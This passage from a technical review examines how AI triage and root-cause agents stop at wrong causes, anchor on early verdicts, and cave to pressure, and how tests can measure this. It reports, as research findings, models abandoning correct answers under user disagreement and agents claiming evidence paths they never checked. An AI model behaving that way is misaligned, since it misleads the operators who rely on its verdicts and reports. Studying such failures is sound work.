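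Such separate scoring could reveal when an agent dismissed an alert without investigating it. But Amazon's published figures for discovered evidence don't separate the 14 attacks that the agent missed from those it caught. The breakdown by attack type also doesn't add up to the overall figures for benign alerts and discovered evidence. Until an independent team runs the test on several agents, the low miss rate in Amazon's test is weak evidence against the higher rates found elsewhere.

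The experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues does let the agent both search and give a benign verdict. Their agent was significantly more accurate than the same model without the investigation steps. But they tested it on only two half-hour stretches of logs, one with an attack and one without, from an earlier release of the dataset family behind ALERT-BENCH. The experiment therefore adds little independent evidence about how often agents dismiss attacks.

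Field data could show how often agents dismiss real attacks in practice, but ordinary operating records are a poor source. *CORTEX* (2025), a study of cooperating triage agents, draws on investigation workflows from production environments and reports substantially fewer false positives than with a single agent. But an agent can also reduce false positives by dismissing more alerts of every kind, including real attacks, as Gemini 4 partly did in Canale's simulation. To find the missed attacks, a security center would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts its agent had closed. If only one alert in 1,000 is an attack, even a sample of 5,000 would contain a few missed attacks at most.

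## How root-cause agents stop at the wrong cause

A root-cause agent can't dismiss the failure as benign, but it can stop too early at a component that is failing only because of a fault elsewhere, like the checkout page in the earlier example.

### How a fault spreads

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed several agents through a staged incident in a demonstration online shop. The arrows show which service calls which.

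```
customer ──> frontend ──> cart ──X──> inventory
             errors       error rate  no errors,
             appear       up 19-fold  requests fall to zero
```

A configuration fault had left the inventory service's address pointing to no running program, so cart's connections to it failed. Cart then returned errors to the frontend, which returned errors to customers. The errors spread in the opposite direction to the calls, which run from left to right in the diagram. Inventory had been receiving about 1,450 requests a minute, but it reported no errors because the requests had stopped reaching it. An agent that looks for the service with the most errors will therefore identify cart.

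One of the agents, Flow-of-Action, follows written troubleshooting procedures. It chose a general procedure that covers measurements and request traces but never opens the logs. After four steps, the part of the agent that decides whether to continue declared cart the root cause. Cart's logs contained hundreds of lines reporting refused connections to inventory, so one more search could have changed the verdict. (Flow-of-Action normally receives the type of fault with the alert and picks its procedure accordingly. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away the answer.)

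A second specialized agent, mABC, also stopped at cart, but for a different reason. It follows the chain of calls and inspects the requests each service receives, so it couldn't detect a service that no longer received any.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the same model as the other two (GPT-6 Luna), compared every component before and during the fault. Cart ranked first again. But Codex then read the records of cart, inventory and the frontend side by side, and found that inventory had served its last request one second before cart's first refused connection. It named inventory as the cause after seven commands.

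### A count of failures on OpenRCA

OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 335 incidents and 68.5 gigabytes of telemetry from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. An agent may have to identify the faulty component, when the fault began and why. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran the benchmark's own agent on every incident with five models of the 2025 generation, making 1,675 runs. The agent has a controller that decides what to check and an executor that writes the code and reports back in a short summary. The share of fully correct answers ranged from 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

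To find out why, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer yes-or-no questions about each run, then verified its classifications themselves. One run could contain several failures.

| Failure | Share of all runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the data | 71.2% | 67–80% |
| Left relevant components or measurements unexamined | 63.9% | 54–74% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34–45% |
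| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12–39% |
| Skipped cross-checks | 18.6% | 12–35% |

Mistaking a symptom for the cause is the closest of these to premature closure. Kim and colleagues define it as treating the first anomaly the agent meets as the root cause without tracing it further, as Flow-of-Action did with cart. Leaving components unexamined often contributes to it. The agents' instructions listed every candidate component and type of measurement, but some agents checked only processor use and never looked at the network.

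Early stopping explains only part of the low scores. More than 92% of the runs fell short of a fully correct answer, and over half of all runs failed without mistaking a symptom for the cause. Models that made this mistake more often also didn't consistently score lower. GPT-5 mini made it most often but had the second-best score, while Claude Sonnet 4 made it least often and had the worst. An agent can examine everything and still be wrong because it misreads the data, and prompts that widened the search did not stop the misreading.

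These counts also have the same hindsight problem as reviews of doctors' errors, and Kim and colleagues do not report how often the same failures occurred in successful runs.

### Which failures go with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues compared correct and incorrect diagnoses. They ran 48,000 simulated incidents with six open models (3 billion to 104 billion parameters) on data from two systems. The best model's first hypothesis had the right component and fault type in 31% of cases on one system and 3.5% on the other. They then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the reasoning traces for 16 types of failure, including invented evidence and arithmetic mistakes.

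Four types of failure most clearly predicted a wrong answer: anchoring on one hypothesis, stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to update a claim that later evidence contradicted. Each was associated with a drop in correctness of at least 15 percentage points. Closing too early and continuing without progress are therefore both among the strongest warning signs in a trace.

This association doesn't show that anchoring causes wrong answers. A difficult incident may lead an agent both to anchor and to answer wrongly. The traces averaged about five types of failure each, so an anchored trace usually had other problems too. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ also tended to anchor more than the Qwen models, one of which was the most accurate overall, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models.

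Some of the associations between reasoning flaws and correct answers are clearly artifacts. Traces that relied on insufficient evidence were correct more often. The agents had to give three hypotheses, even if only one was good. A trace counted as correct if any hypothesis was right and as flawed if any was poorly supported, so a trace with a correct first hypothesis and two weak ones received both labels. Excessive speculation was associated with more correct answers in one type of agent and fewer in another, where 81% of the speculative traces also had an execution error.

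Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran an experiment, as Feng and colleagues did with medical models. They tested GPT-5.2 on the same OpenRCA incidents with and without a rule to prefer the candidate whose anomaly began earliest, since a cause comes before its effects. Removing the rule raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19 out of 78 and reduced the median error in the fault's starting time from 700 seconds to 34.

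The rule may have failed because the half-hour of telemetry for an incident often begins while the system is still recovering from the previous fault, in which case the earliest anomaly would belong to that fault. Gopal and Krishnan did not test this explanation, and they ran the version without the rule only once. But the result suggests that a sensible rule about causes can make an agent settle on the wrong cause when it sees only part of the timeline.

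### Newer models and simpler agents

Kim and colleagues concluded that the agent's design was the main bottleneck, because all five models failed in similar ways. But all five used the same agent, so the study couldn't separate the design's effect from weaknesses the models shared. Later results show that the models mattered a good deal. Gopal and Krishnan ran OpenRCA's agent with GPT-5.2, and their scores for the three systems imply 74 fully correct answers out of 335, or 22%. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, reported scores of 26–37% for OpenRCA's agent with four newer models, although they tested only the latest fifth of each system's incidents.

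Elaborate agent designs have mostly done worse than simple ones. Specialized agents divide the diagnosis into set stages, written procedures or expert roles that vote. Simple agents give the model access to the telemetry and let it decide what to do. Some are general coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, and others are basic loops in which the model writes database queries. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 500 incidents in a train-booking system, and two other studies compared them on public benchmarks.

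| Study | Test | Simple or general agents | Specialized agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 500 incidents, one model | 65–80% | 43–53% |
| Bi and colleagues | 90 incidents from eight datasets, average of up to three models | 65–77% | 16–53% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenRCA, four models | 20–46% | 1–37% |
| Huang and colleagues | RCAEval, four models | 20–57% | 2–11% |

In the study by Bi and colleagues, simple agents beat specialized ones on every model tested with both kinds, with exceptions only on the OpenRCA benchmark. There, OpenRCA's own agent beat Codex with DeepSeek-V4 (28.0% versus 20.2%) and was marginally ahead of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same agent scored at most 11% on RCAEval, so its design seems to suit the benchmark it came with. Bi and colleagues attribute the specialized agents' failures to steps that their programs impose regardless of the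 incident. The shop example fits this explanation, but they did not test it by removing those steps from an agent.

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the first two studies required only the faulty component, while OpenRCA may also require the time and the reason. Current models do well when they only have to name the component. Codex named the right one first in 87.0% of the 90 cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and in 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Bi and colleagues' test is easier than ordinary operations, though, because they excluded incidents whose telemetry showed no evidence of the fault.

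Letting a model investigate also helps more clearly than it once did. Riddell and colleagues found that agents that could look things up were often no more accurate than a single model call that received all the alerts at once. In tests by Bi and colleagues, agents that searched did better than a single call on all six models.

### How soon agents examine the true cause

Stronger models seem to improve root-cause agents mainly by helping them recognize the true cause after querying it, which suggests that early stopping is not the main problem. In tests by Bi and colleagues, replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the share of cases in which the agent ever queried the true cause rose by only two to five points. The median step at which the agent first queried it fell from 17 to 14 for the database-query agent and from 5 to 3 for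 Codex.

The agents also examined fewer components with Sol than with Luna. On average, Codex queried 12% of them instead of 16%, and the database-query agent queried 12% instead of 21%. A short investigation is therefore weak evidence of premature closure when the agent knows where to look. With Luna set to its highest reasoning effort, the database-query agent took 52 actions instead of 30 and first reached the true cause later, at step 22, but its accuracy rose by only a few points.

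Lu and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses took longer than correct ones. With Claude Code, failed runs averaged 63 rounds of queries and successful runs averaged 51. Harder incidents probably explain some of the difference, so the figures don't show that extra searching causes mistakes. But few of the failures can have come from giving up after a brief search.

A long run can still end prematurely. In one example from Lu and colleagues, an agent reached the faulty service at around step 37 but never inspected its measurements. It then returned to the service with the visible symptoms and blamed that one.

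*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has figures that help separate failures to consider the true cause from failures to recognize it. The researchers gave the model Qwen3.7-Plus basic access to measurements from a system of 64 services. In 30% of runs, the model never considered the true cause, and in 28% it named the right service. That leaves roughly 40% of runs in which it considered the right service but chose another.

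More evidence sometimes made the diagnosis worse. Luo and colleagues also gave the model a diagnostic tool that ranks suspects, and the tool's top suspect was correct in more than 80% of runs. The model dropped a correct suspect in 4.2% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 2.7%. When it also had tools for finding unusual measurements, those figures rose to 9.3% and 3.8%. This is the reverse of anchoring, because the model dropped a good explanation when a more striking anomaly appeared. Telling the model to keep looking would not fix this and might give it more chances to drop a correct suspect.

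### What better models have and haven't fixed

Lu and colleagues ran one of the general agents, ThinkDepth.ai, on the same 500 incidents with two models. It failed 104 times with Qwen3.5-Plus and 50 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the researchers classified every failed run, and a run could fall into several categories.

| Failure | Share of Qwen's 104 failed runs | Share of Sonnet's 50 failed runs |
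|---|---|---|
| Misread which side of a call had the fault | 62% | 86% |
| Never checked the resources of a specific component | 64% | 34% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 44% | 30% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 35% | 28% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 33% | 42% |
| Dropped a source after an error or an empty result | 13% | 0% |

The columns have different totals, so a failure can make up more of Sonnet's column even though Sonnet made it less often. The share of all 500 runs that kept an early hypothesis fell from about 7% to 3%, and the share that trusted the loudest anomaly fell from about 7% to 4%. Failures to check a component's resources fell further, from 13% to 3%, but misreading calls fell only from 13% to 9%. The stronger model was much better at gathering evidence but only somewhat better at interpreting it. This agrees with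 Kim and colleagues' finding that misread data was the most common failure, although the two studies define misreading differently.

Accuracy also fell less with Sonnet as the fault got further from the visible symptom. When the fault was two steps away, the agent found it in 86% of cases with Qwen and 88% with Sonnet. At five steps, accuracy was 57% with Qwen and 86% with Sonnet. The five-step group is small (the percentages fit 21 incidents), but Sonnet's accuracy didn't decline steadily over the distances in between either.

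These failures are still linked to wrong answers in newer models. Lu and colleagues checked both successful and failed runs on a separate set of 57 incidents, using six agents with two models. Runs with wrong diagnoses had an average of 3.3 of the 11 failure types, compared with 0.7 for runs with correct ones. The same agent running on different models also failed in more similar ways than different agents did on the same incidents. Kim and colleagues were therefore partly right about design, which seems to influence how an agent fails, although a better model makes the agent fail less often.

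Lu and colleagues then added prompts and tools aimed at these failures, and accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset they tried. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that at least some of the failures cause wrong answers. But it does not show whether early stopping is one of them, because the additions changed several things at once. The agents still misread the direction of a call at least as often as before.

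Prominent symptoms still mislead newer models about the type of fault. When Qwen3.7-Plus could write its own analysis code, it found the right service in 85.4% of the cases Luo and colleagues tested but named the right type of fault in only 41.4%. Random guessing among the five types would give 20%. The model tended to name the fault after the most prominent symptom. It labeled most memory and disk faults as processor faults, and it never identified a disk fault correctly. The agents had no logs or traces in this test, so some faults may have been hard to tell apart. But better analysis tools raised the model's success on memory faults from 29% to 78%, so the available data was often enough to identify those.

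An agent can also name the correct component but explain the fault poorly. Even in successful runs, the agents that Lu and colleagues tested reconstructed only part of the path the fault had taken. *OpenRCA 2.0*, a successor to the original benchmark, checks these paths to detect answers that are correct by luck.

Some mistakes happen because the agent lacks local knowledge, which a better general model would lack too. In a telecom incident from Huang and colleagues, an agent blamed a network-error counter on one machine because it had jumped the most, but that counter was always noisy under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose reading had risen less, from near zero.

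An engineer at a large cloud company made a similar mistake in another of their cases, blaming the database after active database sessions dropped from 391 to 52. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. Processor use in a different part of the system had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that part ended the outage. The engineer noted that session counts on this system fluctuate under load, and checked the processor first when a related alert arrived six days later.

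## Revising an earlier verdict as new alerts arrive

Monitoring, unlike an outage investigation, never finishes. After an agent gives its verdict on an alert, evidence about the same events keeps arriving, mostly as further alerts. One break-in can set off dozens of alerts over several days, and each may look harmless. An agent that judges every alert separately, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did, can give a reasonable verdict each time and still miss the attack.

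### Three dismissals and one attack

Suppose the intruder at the insurance company had spent the week preparing the theft, and the agent had dismissed three alerts.

| Time | Alert | Explanation the agent accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:12 | The backup account logs in from an unfamiliar machine | The company is moving its backups to new servers |
| Wednesday, 14:40 | The account lists every table in the customer database | The new backup software is taking an inventory |
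| Friday, 02:10 | The account sends a large amount of data to an outside address | Scheduled backup |

Suppose the odds that an intruder controls this account in a given week are 0.0005, and each alert is eight times as likely if an intruder does than if not. A single alert raises the odds to 0.004, which is below the escalation threshold of 0.02 from the earlier example, so dismissing each alert on its own looks right. But the first two alerts together raise the odds to 0.032, and all three raise them to 0.256, a probability of about 20%. An agent that combined the alerts would have escalated on Wednesday, two days before the data left.

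The multiplication is valid only if the alerts are independent under each explanation. A real move to new servers might cause all three, and then the later alerts would add much less evidence. The agent could have tested for this on Monday by checking whether the unfamiliar machine was one of the new servers.

### How an early verdict persists

A verdict can persist in the agent's context or memory. After dismissing an alert on Monday, the agent might save the note "backup account now runs from a new server". On Wednesday it reads this guess as fact, since the note doesn't include how little evidence supported it. If the agent then dismisses a second alert because of the note, anyone who reads the record later may mistake that dismissal for independent confirmation of the first.

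Alert grouping can have the same effect. Software may attach a new alert to an existing case that involves the same account or machine, to spare analysts from duplicates. If that case is already closed as benign, the new alert may inherit the verdict without any investigation. Grouping would put the three alerts together, as the agent needed, but under the wrong explanation.

Suppression rules are harder to recover from because they hide later alerts. An analyst tired of alerts about the server move might suppress everything from the backup account for a month. Friday's alert would never appear, and a lack of alerts would no longer be evidence that the account was safe. A rule covering only logins from the new servers' addresses would have left all three alerts visible.

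### Early assumptions in long conversations

Belief revision theory distinguishes losing a reason for a conclusion from learning that the conclusion is false. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, trace this distinction to older AI research, including programs from the 1970s that recorded the justification for each belief. When an assumption failed, these programs could find every conclusion that depended on it. A language model usually has no such record and has only the text of the conversation to work from.

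Park and colleagues gave ten open-weight models a rule: choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. All the models initially chose the right candidate. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, the models correctly kept their answer only 46.7% of the time. The 93.1% is weak evidence of good revision, since a model that abandons its answer whenever a reason for it is withdrawn would also do well on those cases. When the models were allowed to reason briefly, they kept the correct answer 74.5% of the time.

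In longer tasks, models often have the opposite problem of holding on to an early answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with getting the whole instruction at once. Models filled the gaps with assumptions, answered early, and then built on those answers even when later messages contradicted them. On programming and arithmetic, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first answered in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first answered in the last fifth. The early and late answers may have come from different problems, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

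A further test gives better evidence that earlier replies lower performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it arrived in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the score to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when given the same list of pieces with no earlier conversation, so the conversation was still lowering the score even when the model had all the facts. Similarly, many wrong first diagnoses in OncoRounds lasted to the final round, and an outage agent described by Riddell and colleagues kept blaming a data cache after a check had shown that the cache was working normally.

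Newer models still lose accuracy this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test and found a drop of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. They then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it rewrite its final answer. Across five models, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, but a smaller comparison with unedited conversations confirmed that the editing helped. It helped most on tasks that required software commands and made programming worse, probably because earlier code was worth keeping. For a triage agent, this suggests deleting old conclusions while keeping the search results, though the study didn't test that.

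Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. If they are right, the drop may be smaller for triage agents, because their question is clear from the start. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop also occurs on factual questions that require several pieces of evidence, and persists when models can look up documents.

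### Seeing the evidence without using it

Seeing its earlier verdict can make a model less likely to revise it, even when the verdict adds no information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Yet the tested models also overreacted to criticism, giving contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

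Agents can fail to revise a diagnosis for reasons other than stubbornness. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models experiment on simulated networks of 20 genes to find a hidden fault. Where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they diagnosed only 30% of those sessions correctly. They typically ran 16 more experiments after the first informative one, so they had many chances to revise.

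The researchers then showed models a single result, two possible causes and the outcome each cause predicted. Six of the seven models almost always kept or revised a hypothesis correctly. Accuracy was still 88–100% when the models had a full record of experiments and all the predictions, but it fell to 51–74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves. They could recognize a contradiction but often failed to work out what their explanation implied. Similarly, an agent may read Friday's unfamiliar address without realizing that a scheduled backup should have gone to the usual one.

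Memory creates a similar problem when new evidence undermines an old fact without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 such cases built from everyday conversations. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, it recognized the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but in only 30% if the question assumed the old fact was still true. Newer models may do better, but triage agents face many questions of the second kind, such as "Why is the new backup server listing tables?", which assumes that Monday's verdict was right.

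### Giving up a correct verdict

An agent that reopens cases at the slightest doubt is also unsafe. It gets little new information when an analyst asks "are you sure?" without offering evidence, or when the same rule fires a hundred times on one event.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how eleven recent models react to a user's disagreement by comparing conversations that were identical except for a line of disagreement. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when a user disagreed. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, the model gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new calculation. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would have hidden this difference.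 Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so agents that reason before replying may behave differently.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected. On one fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also corrected its own errors about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. Training for both skills together reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

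### Keeping a verdict open to revision

One remedy is to record a dismissal as a provisional verdict with an expiry date. Monday's note could read "probably the server move; machine not checked; expires Friday". The date should depend on how soon the facts could change and how much harm an error could do. Suppression rules need expiry dates most, because they hide the alerts that would prompt someone to reconsider them.

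The best evidence for provisional verdicts is indirect. One memory system that Chao and colleagues studied retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases when new evidence arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. They built a system that labels memories as active, stale or unknown and searches for other memories that a change might affect. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain may be smaller elsewhere because they designed both the test and the system. They did not test expiry dates or security alerts. A label helps only if the agent checks it. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a memory tool that marks facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but by default ignores those marks when it retrieves facts.

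When the agent closes a case, it can also state what would reopen it. For Monday's alert, the conditions might be that the machine is missing from the list of new servers, or that the account contacts an address it hasn't used in the past month. To write these conditions, the agent has to work out in advance what its explanation predicts, which the models in Gogleva's experiment struggled to do. An ordinary program can then check every new alert against them. A bare "are you sure?" wouldn't meet the conditions, so they also protect correct verdicts from being reopened just because someone questions them. However, they cover only developments the agent foresaw.

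*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes an outage diagnosis by an agent that records its beliefs and open questions. After an unproductive search, the agent had to look for evidence that would distinguish a slow database from a problem inside the Java program. It checked processor activity, lowered its confidence in the database explanation and reached the correct diagnosis. This is a single case, and the processor readings alone did not prove the diagnosis.

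The most direct way to deal with the problem in the timeline is to have software link alerts that share an account, machine or address, so that the agent sees Monday's login when it investigates Wednesday's query. Tsegai and colleagues mention two older tools that already do part of this: DeepCASE, which clusters related events for an analyst to review, and HOLMES, which matches alerts to the stages of an attack. A link should carry the earlier evidence as well as the verdict, or it will repeat the grouping error. That evidence should include reassuring findings, because a busy server may have hundreds of alerts a week, and an agent that combined only the suspicious findings would eventually escalate every busy server.

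### Sampling closed cases

Even with these remedies, the only direct way to estimate how many attacks the agent misses among real closed alerts is to reinvestigate a random sample of those alerts. Waiting for damage reveals only the attacks that someone eventually notices, and planting test attacks measures performance only on the planted attacks.

Suppose an agent closes 100,000 alerts in a month, and analysts reinvestigate 2,000 at random and find two real attack alerts. Each sampled alert represents 50 closed ones, so the agent missed an estimated 100 attack alerts. If it correctly escalated 150 others that month, its false-negative rate is about 100/250, or 40%. Because the sample contained only two attack alerts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12 missed alerts to 361, or a false-negative rate of 7% to 71%. Even if the sample had contained none, the agent could plausibly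 have missed up to about 150.

At ten minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about a month's work for two analysts. Oversampling doubtful dismissals, such as those that followed empty searches, makes better use of that time, as long as the calculation adjusts for the unequal sampling. The sample must still include some confident dismissals, because the agent may have been wrong about those too. A second agent could do the reviews more cheaply, but if it runs on the same model it may make the same mistakes.

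Reviewers should not see the original verdict, because a visible answer affected Gemma's second choice. They need the evidence that arrived afterwards, since a reviewer who saw only the evidence available on Monday morning would probably dismiss the login again. The sample should also include alerts that suppression rules have hidden, which is possible only if the system keeps a record of them.

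## Tests that catch both stopping too early and stopping too late

Reinvestigating closed alerts gives an estimate of how many attacks an agent misses, but it doesn't show why the agent stopped. Testers can study that with staged incidents whose causes they already know. Many such tests score only the final answer, so an agent gets full marks whether it guesses correctly after one lookup or finds the answer after five searches and runs forty more.

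### Correct answers without the evidence

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often outage agents name the right cause without connecting it to the failure. They built 500 test incidents by injecting faults and tracing each one forward to the symptom it produced, so they knew both the cause and the path. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but linked it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About 19% of the correct diagnoses lacked such a path.

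An agent can also report a path that it never checked. Lu and colleagues asked their agents for a path at the end of each run but didn't require a query behind every link. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) recorded what agents opened while diagnosing faults in databases. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps upstream supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents blame the right table, but only one has inspected the exchange rates and the payments that depend on them. The other has read little more than the dashboard figure and a log. *DataTrace* counts a correct answer as unsupported if the agent examined less than half of a reference set of evidence.

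Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, and about 18% of their correct answers were unsupported. Stronger models were right more often, but the unsupported share stayed between 15% and 23%.

Some of these answers were more than lucky guesses. All 75 unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message, and none came from the 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults. When a renamed column caused the failure, the message exposed the column. In a pilot, GPT-5 got every such case right, but DataTrace marked 92% of its answers as unsupported. An engineer might reasonably stop after reading the message too. Whether stopping is premature depends on which other explanations the message ruled out, and a count of opened objects can't measure that.

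Tests that compare an answer's wording with a reference have a different weakness, which is that a wrong diagnosis can score well. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of public incident reports and compared the predicted causes with the engineers' own accounts. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support cases because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model blamed the file-upload function and still scored well. Engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B the fault, so a model can copy A from the summary, get B wrong and still match much of the text. An outage agent that stopped at the checkout page would also get credit for matching the symptom.

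The researchers checked 375 predictions from three of the models by hand and found only 26.4% correct. GPT-4.1 was right 34 times out of 125, but it averaged 80–82 out of 100 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Even the weakest of the eight models averaged at least 77.

### Cases built around the decision to stop

A tester can turn the insurance company's alert into a pair of cases that differ by one decisive fact. In one version of the logs, the backup account has sent data to the outside address every night for a month, and in the other it never has. An agent that gives both versions the same verdict has ignored this fact, whatever reasons it gives. If the tester gives credit only when both verdicts are right, an agent that always dismisses alerts scores zero, whereas it would score half if the cases were graded separately. Pairs also remove giveaways such as the name of the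 detection rule, which almost separated attacks from benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH. A model's answers can vary between identical runs, so the tester should run each version several times.

In other cases, escalation should be the right answer. Suppose the tester deletes the record of past transfers and leaves a visible gap in the log. Theft and backup both remain possible, so the agent should hand the case to an analyst. This specifically tests whether the agent recognizes that the evidence is insufficient. The test must also include the version with the complete log, or an agent that always escalates would pass. CloudIR-Bench's manual check penalized such caution by counting a refusal to name a cause as a wrong answer. The three models refused only 16 times in 375, although they had only a short summary to work from.

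A tester can check for anchoring by placing a misleading clue early in one run and late in another, as Al Essa's experiment did with students. For example, the phrase "scheduled backup" could appear in the alert's title or only in the last search result. An agent that chooses its own searches may never reach the late clue, so the tester can supply the same prepared results in two orders, let the agent continue, and compare the verdicts.

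Testing the agent's search requires a decisive record that the agent can get only by making another query. As in the medical tests, a second version supplies this record at the start to show whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from misjudging the evidence. A third version has no such record, and an agent that keeps looking for one long after it has run out of useful searches is stalling.

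Test cases with two simultaneous faults can reveal search satisficing, which is stopping the search after finding one fault. For example, a full disk and a faulty software release might both slow the checkout page, and the agent should report both. The test also needs cases with a single fault, so that an agent can't pass by always naming two causes, and it must not reveal how many faults there are. Gopal and Krishnan gave their agents that number on the original OpenRCA benchmark, so the agents didn't have to decide whether to look for another fault. In OpenRCA 2.0, agents found at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases but the exact set in only 20.7%. Missed faults probably explain part of the gap, but an answer that included a service that wasn't at fault would also fail the stricter test.

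To catch stalling, the tester can add a deadline after which delay does more harm than error. Suppose the penalty for a needless escalation is 10 points. An intruder spends five minutes preparing files, then starts copying them, and each minute of copying adds a penalty of 50 points. Searching does almost no harm until minute five. If the agent then still puts the probability of theft at 30%, the expected penalty for another minute of searching is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, while the expected penalty for escalating immediately is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent should escalate, even though a backup is more likely than theft. A second version with the same evidence and no copying should let the agent search for longer. An agent that knows these penalties and stops at the same point in both versions isn't taking delay into account.

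### Measures that need each other

The basic measures come from the four outcomes of triage: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

- false-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- investigation load = (TP + FP) / all alerts
- reliability of dismissals = TN / (TN + FN)

A total cost combines the errors with the cost of searching and delay. E, M and c are the costs of a needless escalation, a missed attack and a search, as before, and d is the damage per minute of delay:

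total cost = E × FP + M × FN + c × searches + d × minutes before real attacks reach an analyst

The table shows these measures for the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are attacks, with E = 1 and M = 50. The third policy makes up to three searches, escalates the alert on the first hit, and dismisses it if there are no hits. Each search takes one minute and carries no other penalty.

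| Policy | Correct verdicts | False-negative rate | Investigation load | Reliability of dismissals | Cost if delay is free | Cost if delay costs 5 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 95% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Escalate everything | 5% | 0% | 100% | No dismissals | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Search up to three times | 85.4% | 21.6% | 17.5% | 98.7% | 6,755 | 10,035 |

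Dismissing everything gives the most correct verdicts and the lowest load, while escalating everything gives the lowest false-negative rate. Searching has the lowest total cost if delay is not counted. But it adds a total of 656 minutes of delay to the 392 attacks it catches, so escalating everything has a lower total cost once each minute of delay costs more than about 4.2. A tester who leaves out delay could therefore choose the wrong agent.

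Two further measures describe the investigation itself. Kwok and colleagues call them evidence recall and evidence precision:

- evidence recall = relevant items examined / all relevant items
- evidence precision = relevant items examined / all items examined

Low recall can be a sign that an agent stopped too early, and low precision can be a sign that it searched needlessly. An agent that opens every log has perfect recall but low precision. An agent that finds another valid route to the cause can get an unfairly low recall score. DataTrace accepts only one set of evidence per case, and in 7 of its 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

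### Wrong confidence and wrong decisions

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated probabilities and how often events occur. If an agent gives alert i a probability pᵢ of being an attack, and yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, two common measures are:

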